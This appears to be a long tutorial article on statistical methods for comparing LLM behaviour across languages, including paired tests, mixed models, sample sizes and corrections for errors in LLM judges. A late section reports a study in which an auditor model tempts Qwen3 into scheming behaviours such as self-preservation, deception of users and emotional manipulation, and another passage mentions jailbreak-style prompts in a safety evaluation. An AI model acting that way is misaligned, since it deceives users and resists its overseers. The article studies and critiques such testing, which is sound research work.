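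The formula is an approximation, while an exact version calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly and gives a p-value of 0.008 here. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. The choice matters mainly for borderline results. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared two models that were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions. The approximation gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054.

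A very small test can't reach significance, even if every disagreement goes the same way. With five such disagreements, the exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared AI and human judges on at most eight audio clips at a time. In some comparisons, every disagreement favoured the same judge, but there were too few for a significant result.

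The engineer also needs to know how large the gap might be. With n files, the standard error of the gap is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(42 − 1.62) / 200 = 3.2 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 3 to 15 points. If the English and Chinese verdicts had come from two different sets of 200 files, the standard error would have been 4.3 points and the interval about 1 to 17. Using the same files removes the chance that one language was tested on an easier set.

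The flip rate in this example is 21% (42 of 200 files), which doesn't show a direction. If the disagreements had split 21 to 21, the flip rate would be the same but the gap would be zero. The flip rate is also a poor way to detect a lean. By the earlier formula, the flip rate between languages exceeds the average repeat baseline by the average squared effect of language. If Chinese lowered the probability of a flag by 9 points on every file, the excess would be 0.09², or about 0.8 percentage points. An engineer who compared a flip rate of 21% with a baseline of 20% might dismiss a bias that makes the model miss nine more flaws in every hundred.

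Random noise probably accounts for some of the 42 disagreements, and it makes a systematic bias harder to detect. The engineer should also make this table for the sound files, to distinguish lower ability from a higher threshold.

### Twenty-five runs are not twenty-five files

McNemar's test needs one verdict per file in each language. With repeated runs, it is tempting to pool all the answers and treat each as a separate observation. Suppose the engineer has only eight flawed files and runs each one 25 times per language:

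| File | Flags in English | Flags in Chinese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | −40 points |
| B | 17 | 11 | −24 points |
| C | 22 | 17 | −20 points |
| D | 14 | 10 | −16 points |
| E | 18 | 15 | −12 points |
| F | 9 | 7 | −8 points |
| G | 12 | 13 | +4 points |
| H | 8 | 11 | +12 points |
| All | 120 of 200 | 94 of 200 | −13 points |

A test that treats these as 200 independent answers in each language gives a p-value of about 0.009. But the 25 English runs of file A all concern the same code, so they give a good estimate of how the model judges that file and no information about how it would judge another.

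The simplest remedy is to average within each file first. That leaves eight differences, with an average of −13 points and a standard deviation of 16.2. The standard error is 16.2/√8, or 5.7 points. With so few files, the 95% interval must extend more than 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average, and it runs from about −27 to +1. The data are therefore compatible with no effect on files in general.

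A permutation test reaches a similar result without assuming any particular distribution. If language made no difference, the labels "English" and "Chinese" would be interchangeable. Swapping them for a file reverses the sign of its difference, and eight files allow 2⁸, or 256, combinations of swaps. In 18 of these, the average difference is at least 13 points in either direction, so the p-value is 18/256, or 0.07. With hundreds of files there are too many combinations to list, so software tries several thousand at random. It has to swap all the runs of a file together, because shuffling individual runs would ignore the variation between files.

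The cluster bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling whole files. Software draws eight files at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs of each file it draws. It then calculates the average difference, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Here that range would be roughly −23 to −3 points, which is too narrow because eight files are too few to represent the variety of real code. This problem largely disappears with a few hundred files, and Wang shows that the bootstrap then agrees with a test based on random signs.

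*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is its accuracy on all questions of that kind. This distinction explains why the pooled test gave such a different answer. If the engineer cares only about these eight files, the noise between runs is the only source of error, so the standard error is about 4.8 points and the language effect is clearly significant. But someone choosing a prompt language for future audits needs to know whether the effect holds for other files of this kind, and these eight files don't support that conclusion.

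Translated questions can cause the same mistake, because a model that finds a question hard in one language often finds it hard in the others. MGSM is a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated that the standard error of a model's overall MGSM score was 1.62 points when all the translations of a question were treated as one cluster, compared with 0.86 points when each translation was treated as independent.

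Files from the same project can also form clusters if they share an author's habits or a recurring flaw. Kotawala found a similar pattern in MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Two models were 6.6 points apart, and 432 questions would have been enough to detect that gap if the questions were independent. But the gap came largely from particular subjects, and allowing for this raised the required number to 13,621. If the engineer's files come from 20 projects, the bootstrap should therefore resample whole projects. This also keeps each flawed file with its repaired copy.

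### One model for files, wordings and runs

Averaging within files doesn't account for the particular wordings of the prompt. A mixed-effects model can account for files, wordings and repeated runs together. Its fixed effects are specific conditions, such as English and Chinese. It treats its random effects as draws from a larger population, such as all the files or wordings the engineer might have used.

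Let p be the probability that the model flags file i in a run with wording w, and let L be 0 for English and 1 for Chinese. A suitable model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁L + uᵢ + vᵢL + r_w

The left side is the log-odds of a flag. Odds of 4 mean four flags for every pass, or a probability of 80%. Using log-odds keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1.

| Term | What it represents | Invented estimate |
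|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Log-odds of a flag for a typical file in English | 1.4 |
| β₁ | Typical effect of switching to Chinese | −0.9 |
| uᵢ | How much easier or harder file i is to flag than a typical file | Standard deviation 1.5 |
| vᵢ | How far the effect of Chinese on file i differs from the typical effect | Standard deviation 0.6 |
| r_w | Effect of one particular wording within its language | Standard deviation 0.3 |

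The estimate of −0.9 multiplies the odds of a flag by e^−0.9, or about 0.4, which is close to the ratio of disagreements in the table of 200 files, 12/30. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports the same kind of ratio alongside McNemar's test. If the model flags a file in 80% of English runs, the odds fall from 4 to 1.6 and the probability falls to about 62%. If it flags a file in 98% of English runs, the probability falls only to about 95%. The same change in odds can mean very different changes in percentage points, so the engineer should convert the result into an average change in the hit rate before deciding whether it matters.

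The term vᵢ lets the effect of language vary between files. If the effect has a mean of −0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.6, Chinese would raise the probability of a flag on about 7% of files and lower it on the rest. Without vᵢ, the estimate of β₁ would look too precise, because the software would count repeated runs of one file as independent evidence about the effect on all files.

Testing more files doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of wordings. With five wordings in each language, that choice adds a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/5), or 0.19, to the language effect. With one wording in each, it would add 0.42, nearly half the size of the effect.

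In the statistical package lme4, the formula is

flag ~ language + (1 + language | file) + (1 | wording)

The wordings need separate labels in each language, so that the software doesn't treat the first English and first Chinese versions as the same wording. *TRIAGE* (2024), a test of how models prioritise patients in mass-casualty simulations, used almost the same structure to compare models. It let each question have its own difficulty and its own effect on the comparison, and added a random effect for the prompt's syntax.

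*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that standard errors can be too small when testers ignore variation from the choice of prompt and grading model. In a safety test and a political classification task, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included this variation. In simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because more items narrowed the intervals without reducing the error from using one wording and one grading model.

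According to NIST, mixed models can give more precise estimates than simple averages, but they require more assumptions. They also estimate a variance poorly from only a few examples. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulated grades from three language models. The estimated variance in how strictly the models graded was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings and suggests treating the models as fixed if there are only a few. An engineer with one model and two languages can easily treat the model and languages as fixed, since the conclusion is about them.

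### How many files are enough?

The engineer should choose the number of files before the test, from the smallest gap that would matter. Miller gives a formula for paired comparisons. With k runs per file in each language, it becomes

number of files = 7.85 × (V + 2R/k) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest gap worth detecting, V is the variance of the language effect across files, and R is the variance between runs, treated in this version as the same in both languages. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size δ at the usual 0.05 level. A small pilot can give rough estimates of V and R.

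Using the earlier values of 0.02 for V and 0.2 for R, a test for a gap of 5 percentage points needs:

| Runs per file in each language | Files needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,319 | 2,638 |
| 5 | 314 | 3,140 |
| 10 | 189 | 3,780 |
| 50 | 88 | 8,800 |
| Unlimited | 63 | Unlimited |

Running the model once on each of 1,319 files takes the fewest calls, but finding and labelling that many flawed files would take far more work than running the model again. Ten runs per file is probably better, since it needs only a seventh as many files and about 40% more calls. Going from 10 runs to 50 reduces the number of files by another 101 but more than doubles the calls. Extra runs stop helping once 2R/k is much smaller than V.

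If the engineer plans only one run per file, the flip rate can replace V and R:

number of files = 7.85 × (flip rate − gap²) / gap²

With a flip rate of 21%, detecting a 9-point gap takes 196 files, so the 200-file example was barely large enough. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 650 files, and a 3-point gap about 1,820.

General-purpose calculators can give the wrong sample size for paired data. Kotawala considers two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30 between their results. A test needs 1,028 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap. Three common tools return the number needed in each of two separate groups, and a user who simply adjusts that number for the correlation gets 515, which would make the chance of detection well under 80%.

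These formulas assume that the wording is fixed. Once the engineer runs out of files, trying new wordings is usually better than repeating old ones. Messing compared ways of allocating a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key. Asking every question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as a plan that first added questions and then wordings. When more calls were available, that plan also had about half the error of asking each question once with a single wording.

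### Many languages, many chances to be wrong

Suppose the engineer compares English with 15 other languages on four models. That makes 60 tests, and if language had no effect, about three would still have p-values below 0.05. An engineer who reported only those three would appear to have found bias in three combinations of language and model.

Several corrections prevent this. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's method compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one above its limit. The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the p-value in position j with 0.05 × j/m, finds the last one within its limit, and accepts that result and all those before it. Here is an invented comparison of English with five languages:

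| Language | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.0055 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Hindi | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Arabic | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Turkish | 0.038 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Spanish | 0.40 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The difference from English is significant only for Chinese under Bonferroni, for Chinese and Hindi under Holm, and for every language except Spanish under Benjamini-Hochberg. Bonferroni and Holm keep the probability of even one false finding below 5%. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results to 5%. It suits a first search for languages that need a closer look, while Holm is safer if the company will publish the result or withdraw a product because of it. Holm's guarantee also holds when the tests depend on one another.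 They do here, because an unusually lucky set of English runs would make all five other languages look worse.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared the similarity of different models' answers with that of different people's answers in 13 languages. The difference remained significant in 12 of them after Holm's correction.

A correction works only if it covers every test the engineer ran. The software library *evalci* (2026) therefore applies it to all the comparisons, not just those the user chooses to report. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) names a set of primary tests, corrects for those, and labels the others exploratory. Correcting for fewer tests reduces the number of files needed. With Bonferroni, five comparisons require about 1.5 times as many files as one, and Kotawala calculates that 40 comparisons require 2.1 times as many.

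### Showing that a gap is negligible

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two languages give the same results, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. In *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025), two models were 14.3 points apart on one set of German questions, but the p-value was 0.39. This doesn't mean the models were equally accurate.

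The engineer can use an equivalence test to show that a gap is negligible. She first chooses a margin, such as 5 percentage points, below which a difference wouldn't affect any decision. Two one-sided tests, one for each direction, then check whether the data rule out a gap of 5 points or more. In practice, the engineer calculates a 90% confidence interval and checks whether all of it lies between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error.

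These examples assume a flip rate of 21%:

| Files | Observed gap | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Negligible by the 5-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9 points | 3.8 to 14.2 | Yes | Not shown |
| 200 | 1 point | −4.3 to 6.3 | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 1 point | −1.4 to 3.4 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 1 point | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

With 200 files and a 1-point gap, the engineer can't tell whether the languages differ. With 20,000 files, the same gap is real but too small to matter. If the true gap is zero, the test needs about 720 files for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within 5 points.

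An engineer who picks the margin after seeing the results can make almost any gap look negligible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore fixes its margins in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, to check for false positives. The engineer could do the same with two batches of English runs.

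Another option is Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a stated prior assumption and gives a range of probable values for the effect. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) adds such an analysis to every accuracy result that isn't significant, so that readers can see how large an effect is still compatible with the data.

The false-alarm rates need their own test, because they could differ even if the hit rates are equivalent. Opposite effects on different files could also have cancelled out, in which case vᵢ would have a large spread in the mixed model.

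### Dividing up the variation

When a test covers several models, languages and topics, a single gap can't describe the results. Variance components show how much of the variation in the scores comes from each factor and from particular combinations of factors. Suppose two models look for two kinds of flaw, and these are their hit rates:

| | Login flaws, English | Login flaws, Chinese | Data leaks, English | Data leaks, Chinese |
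|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 81% | 63% | 57% | 71% |
| Model B | 85% | 67% | 61% | 75% |

Averaged over everything else, English scores 71% and Chinese 69%, so language seems hardly to matter. But Chinese lowers the hit rate by 18 points for login flaws and raises it by 14 points for data leaks. Splitting the variance of the eight scores gives:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
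| Model | 4 | 5% |
| Language | 1 | 1% |
| Kind of flaw | 16 | 19% |
| Language × kind of flaw | 64 | 75% |

The figure for language is the square of the distance between each language's average and the overall average of 70%, which is 1 point squared, or 1. The last row is an interaction, which is what remains of each cell's score after subtracting the overall average and the separate effects. For Model A's login flaws in English, the overall average is 70, and the effects are −2 for the model, +1 for the language and +4 for the kind of flaw. These add up to 73, but the score is 81, so the interaction is 8 points. It has the same size in every cell, and its square is 64.

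Correcting all the Chinese results by the average gap of 2 points would be useless here. The company would do better to choose a prompt language for each kind of flaw, if the pattern holds on other files. Real scores also contain random noise, which researchers estimate from the variation within each cell and subtract.

Two tasks can have the same average score but different patterns of variation. In NIST's analysis of 22 models, a set of models scored about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. On the table questions, the models were more consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. Repeating each question more times would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the table score, while adding questions would help the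 table score more.

### Eleven models in sixteen languages

*Clash of Languages* (November 2026) applies this method to political writing. Eleven models wrote about 14 topics, from immigration to public transport, in 16 languages. For each of the 2,464 combinations of model, topic and language, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. Each passage came from a different prompt, and there were about 74,000 passages in total.

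The researchers wanted to know where each model's neutral writing fell between its own arguments for and against. They used three programs that turn a text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. In every cell, they trained a probe, which is a simple statistical classifier, to tell the ten passages in favour from the ten against. They then applied the probe to the neutral passages. If it gives a passage a probability q of belonging to the "in favour" group, the score is

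score = 2q − 1

A passage scores +1 if it resembles the arguments in favour, −1 if it resembles those against, and 0 if the probe can't assign it to either side. The researchers put the three programs' scores on a common scale and averaged them over the ten neutral passages to get what they call the cell's neutral point. This didn't require anyone to translate the passages or decide which position was left-wing.

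The variance of the scores split as follows:

| Source of variation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Differences within a cell | 88.0% |
| Language × topic | 6.4% |
| Topic | 3.1% |
| Language × topic × model | 1.1% |
| Language | 1.0% |
| Language × model | 0.3% |
| Topic × model | 0.1% |
| Model | 0.04% |

The systematic part is every row except the first, and these rows add up to 12% of the total variance. Language and its interaction with topic make up 62% of the systematic part, and the four rows that involve the model make up 12% of it, so language explains about five times as much systematic variance as the choice of model. But language explains only about 7.4% of the total variance. Most of the rest comes from differences in genre, angle and wording between prompts within a cell. Repeating the neutral requests to five models at temperature 0 barely changed the share within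 cells, so random sampling explains little of it.

The effect of language has almost no consistent direction across topics, so a test that averaged over topics would have missed most of it. The widest gap in the study was on democracy, where neutral passages in Arabic were much closer to the arguments in favour than neutral passages in Japanese were. Chinese and Portuguese were far apart on public transport, in the same direction for all 11 models, but the gap narrowed or reversed on most other topics.

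The models also shared much of the pattern. The researchers predicted each model's scores for every language and topic from the average of the other ten models. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.61 and ranged from 0.35 to 0.78. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the language labels 500 times for each model, which gave an average correlation of almost exactly zero. They estimate that the correlation would be about 0.9 without the noise from having only ten neutral passages per cell.

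However, all the models received the same prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 had translated once into each language, so the wording of a translation could have shifted them all in the same direction. To estimate how much wording matters, the researchers compared five interchangeable words for the neutral stance, such as "about" and "regarding". Changing the word moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. Small differences in wording probably don't explain the whole language effect, but they could explain a good part of it. Only a second, independent translation could separate the effect of wording from the effect of language.

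The measure can also miss a bias, because it compares a model's neutral writing only with that model's own arguments in the same language. For example, on a common scale of favourability, a model's English passages might score −8 when arguing against, 0 when neutral and +8 when arguing in favour. If its Chinese passages scored −3, +5 and +13, each would be 5 points more favourable than its English counterpart, but the neutral point would be the same in both languages because the neutral passages would still lie halfway between the two sides.

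Conversely, the neutral point can move even if the neutral text doesn't change. This happens if only the Chinese arguments against the position become milder, moving from −8 to −4, because the neutral text is then closer to that side. This is a realistic worry, because a language model that graded the passages rated arguments against a position as more hedged than arguments in favour in all 16 languages.

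Human readers only partly agreed with the probe. Three people rated passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian on a five-point scale from opposed to supportive. Their ratings correlated with the probe's scores at about 0.34 for individual passages, while the ratings of two readers of the English passages correlated with each other at 0.64. For topic averages, the correlation with the probe was higher, at 0.51 to 0.77. These checks compared topics within one language, so they don't directly confirm that the probe measures differences between languages correctly.

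The researchers also tested whether the neutral points matched people's views in the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. None of the 11 topics they could compare showed a significant correlation after correction for multiple tests. With only 16 languages, the test could have detected only a strong correlation, and the researchers don't present the result as proof that no correlation exists.

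The relative sizes of the language and model effects may be quite different for other tasks. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models interpret "if" sentences and found that models differed from each other far more than individual models differed across languages. Some models were right more than 75% of the time in every language, while others were close to chance in all of them. An engineer comparing tools for code review would have to measure these effects on code.

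## Is the bias in the answers or in the tool that scores them?

Software can read the 1 or 0 at the end of each reply in the code review, but it can't easily tell whether the explanation names the planted flaw. With 20,000 replies to read, the engineer would probably give this job to an LLM judge. If the judge misreads more explanations in Chinese than in English, the hit rate will look lower in Chinese even if the model finds the same flaws in both languages. The measured gap has two parts:

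gap in scores = gap in the answers + gap caused by the judge's errors

More files and runs make the total more precise but don't separate the two parts.

### When one language drives the result

*Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) examined this problem using 12,933 answers about 20 brands that operate in Central and Eastern Europe. Each of three AI services answered 15 prompts for each brand in each of eight languages (Czech, English, Estonian, Hungarian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish and Slovak). A small language model then classified each answer as negative, neutral or positive. Neutral answers scored 0, positive answers scored the classifier's confidence in that label, and negative answers scored its confidence with a minus sign.

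An analysis of variance components assigned 26.5% of the variation in scores to language and only 1.5% to brand. At face value, the language of the question mattered far more than the company. But when Żatuchin removed the English answers and repeated the analysis, the share for language fell to 5.1%. Removing any other single language left it between 26.8% and 28.0%. The counts show why English matters so much:

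| Language | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 591 (36.5%) | 1,018 (62.8%) | 11 (0.7%) |
| The other seven | 77 (0.7%) | 10,861 (96.0%) | 375 (3.3%) |

The English answers may really have been more critical. But the classifier's developers had tuned it on tweets in eight languages, and English is the only one of them in the study. In Polish or Latvian, the classifier may miss criticism and label the answer "neutral". It also processes only the beginning of a long answer and doesn't take into account which brand is under study, so it can count criticism of a competitor. There were no human labels to check its scores against. Żatuchin therefore treats the language component as a property of the answers as this classifier scored them, not of the answers themselves.

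### How a judge's errors create a gap

Two rates describe a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. For a judge that looks for unsafe answers, sensitivity (its hit rate) is the share of unsafe answers it flags, and specificity (1 minus its false-alarm rate) is the share of safe answers it passes.

Suppose 25% of a model's answers are unsafe in both English and Chinese, but the judge is less accurate in Chinese:

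| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe answers | 25% | 25% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Unsafe answers flagged, as a share of all answers | 22.5% | 18.75% |
| Safe answers flagged, as a share of all answers | 3.75% | 11.25% |
| Unsafe answers according to the judge | 26% | 30% |

The judge reports more unsafe answers in Chinese although it catches fewer of them, because it also flags more safe ones. The share it reports is

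observed = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For English, this is (0.2625 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.2125/0.85, which is 25%. For Chinese, it is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.85 − 1), or 0.15/0.60, which is also 25%, so the gap disappears. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on imperfect screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges.

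The bottom of the fraction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe answers equally often. If a judge has the same two rates in both languages, then

observed gap = J × true gap

A judge with a J of 0.6 would report a true gap of 10 points as 6. A judge that is equally inaccurate in every language therefore hides part of any real difference between languages. If its accuracy varies by language, it can also produce a difference that isn't real.

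### The price of few human labels

Testers have to estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its verdicts with human labels, and the estimates are uncertain when there are few labels. Suppose people label 40 unsafe and 40 safe answers in Chinese, and the judge gets 30 of the unsafe ones and 34 of the safe ones right, which gives the rates in the table. If the judge had made one more mistake on a safe answer, the corrected share would be 22% instead of 25%.

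Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected share. Let θ be the corrected share and p the observed one, with n judged answers, m₁ labelled unsafe answers and m₀ labelled safe ones:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

Judging more answers shrinks only the first term. Even with unlimited judged answers, the standard error with 40 labels of each kind would be 3.3 percentage points in English and 7.6 in Chinese. The Chinese error is larger partly because dividing by J² magnifies every uncertainty when the judge is poor. The corrected gap between the languages is zero, but its 95% interval runs from about −16 to +16 points.

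Resampling is another way to include this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94 to estimate how many pairs drawn from different reviews were similar. It redrew both rates and the papers under review at random 10,000 times, then took the middle 95% of the corrected results. The correction formula gives a negative estimate when the judge flags fewer pairs than its false-alarm rate alone would produce, so the study set negative estimates to zero.

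Measuring the two rates only in English would save money, but the correction could then widen the false gap. In the example, applying the English rates to the Chinese result would give (0.30 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85, or 29.4%, and the false gap would grow from 3.75 points before correction to 4.4 points after it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a worse failure when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using one set of rates for both models could make the better model look worse with high confidence. The paper compared models rather than languages, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Testers should estimate J separately for every condition they compare, and be cautious even with corrected scores if J is low.

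### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula works with yes-or-no verdicts. Prediction-powered inference is more general, since it also handles ratings and other numerical scores. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

estimate = human average on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the labelled sample)

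Suppose the judge flags 30% of all Chinese answers. People label a random 200 of them and find 27% unsafe, but the judge flags 33% of the same 200. The sample seems to contain a higher share of unsafe answers than the whole collection, so the estimate should be lower than 27%. If λ is 0, the formula leaves out the judge's results and gives 27%. If λ is 1, as in the original version of the method, it gives 24%. A refinement called PPI++ uses the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance. Here that is about 0.5, which gives 25.5%.

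With 200 random labels in each language, the judge's rates from the earlier example and an unlimited supply of judged answers, the standard errors are:

| Method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |
| Correction formula | 2.0 points | 4.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |

In Chinese, the correction formula gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge and using only the human labels. Lee and colleagues found the same with real data. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate the more precise one. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

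Prediction-powered inference can give wrong estimates if unsafe answers are more common in the labelled sample than in the rest. The correction formula still works in that case, so testers can deliberately label extra unsafe answers, but the judge's two rates must be the same for labelled and unlabelled answers. Labelling a random sample from each language meets both conditions.

### Ten languages and one judge

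*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest government-led test of this problem. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led it, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into breaking its instructions. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and people then checked those judgements.

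The judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu, 10.6% of the Mandarin, 8.9% of the Farsi, 8.3% of the French and 6.7% of the Korean. The rate was at most 5% for each of the other four languages, including English. The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, someone asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named man's hair, and the model explained what the test would require and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer did not accept it.

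Detailed counts for 400 Japanese answers from each model show how much the judge missed:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Also unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 51% | 37% |
| Acceptable answers that the judge flagged | 0 | 0 |

With the judge alone, the measured share of unacceptable answers would have been 10.3% for one model, about half the true figure, and 2.8% for the other, just over a third of the true figure. The difference in sensitivity between the models could be due to chance.

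These figures don't prove that the judge reads Japanese badly. In this part of the test, 62% of the outputs for Japanese prompts were in English, and one model answered more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts in English. Each language also had its own human reviewers, who may have differed in strictness. The set of prompts also varied by language, and attempts at trickery caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where they were tested. In Kiswahili, the judge was sometimes stricter than people and rejected answers they accepted. The institutes ran the test in early 2025, and current judges may do better.

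AI judges can also be lenient for reasons unrelated to language. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students. Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have matched people's verdicts 92.5% of the time. Because a nearly useless judge can have a high overall agreement rate, testers should report both sensitivity and specificity for each language.

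### Does a model scheme more in Vietnamese?

An AI model schemes if it secretly pursues goals of its own while pretending to cooperate. Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, tested Qwen3-30B-A3B for such behaviour in six languages. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, stages a conversation that tempts the tested model to misbehave, and another model judges the transcript. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored five behaviours from 1 to 10:

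| Behaviour | Chinese | English | Spanish | Arabic | Portuguese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional manipulation | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Self-preservation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Self-serving bias | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Deception towards the user | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Encouraging a user's delusions | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
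| Average | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The researchers estimated that English and Chinese dominate Qwen's training text and classed the other four languages as lower-resource. The average score was 34.2% higher in those four, at 2.77 compared with 2.07. That percentage depends on the scale starting at 1. If the same scale ran from 0 to 9, the difference would be 66%. Some of the behaviours, such as encouraging delusions, don't require a hidden goal.

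About half of the gap comes from self-preservation, whose averages could reflect as few as five scenarios. Excluding self-preservation reduces the gap to 18%. The reported significance (p = 0.039) comes from shuffling the table's 30 scores as if they were independent, although each language contributes five. If whole languages were shuffled instead, there would be only 15 ways to choose two of the six, so even the most extreme result would have a p-value of 1/15, or 0.067.

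The team did little to check the judge. They reviewed ten transcripts per language by hand and found that the scores matched the behaviour, but ten correct verdicts are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%. This kind of review could also easily miss a bias of 0.7 points, the size of the reported gap, because a reader who thinks a score of 3 is reasonable might also accept a 2.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, may have biased the scores by language. In the feedback test by Jain and colleagues, that model caught 53.5% of the invalid items, the most of any model, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the fewest. Those rates don't apply to scheming, but they give no reason to assume the judge is accurate.

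The auditor, another Gemini model, may also have behaved differently in each language. It used the language under test, so Qwen did not have the same conversation in Vietnamese as in English. Language instructors checked ten translated samples, but only in Chinese and Spanish. The scores are a reason to investigate whether Qwen schemes more in some languages, but they don't establish that it does.

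### Ways to check the judge

Human labels in every language are the most direct check, and they provide the rates used in the correction formula. Researchers often collect them only in the languages where they are easiest to get. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language. In one of those 23, they built a judge for five languages but checked it only in English. Eight of the 33 papers reported no check.

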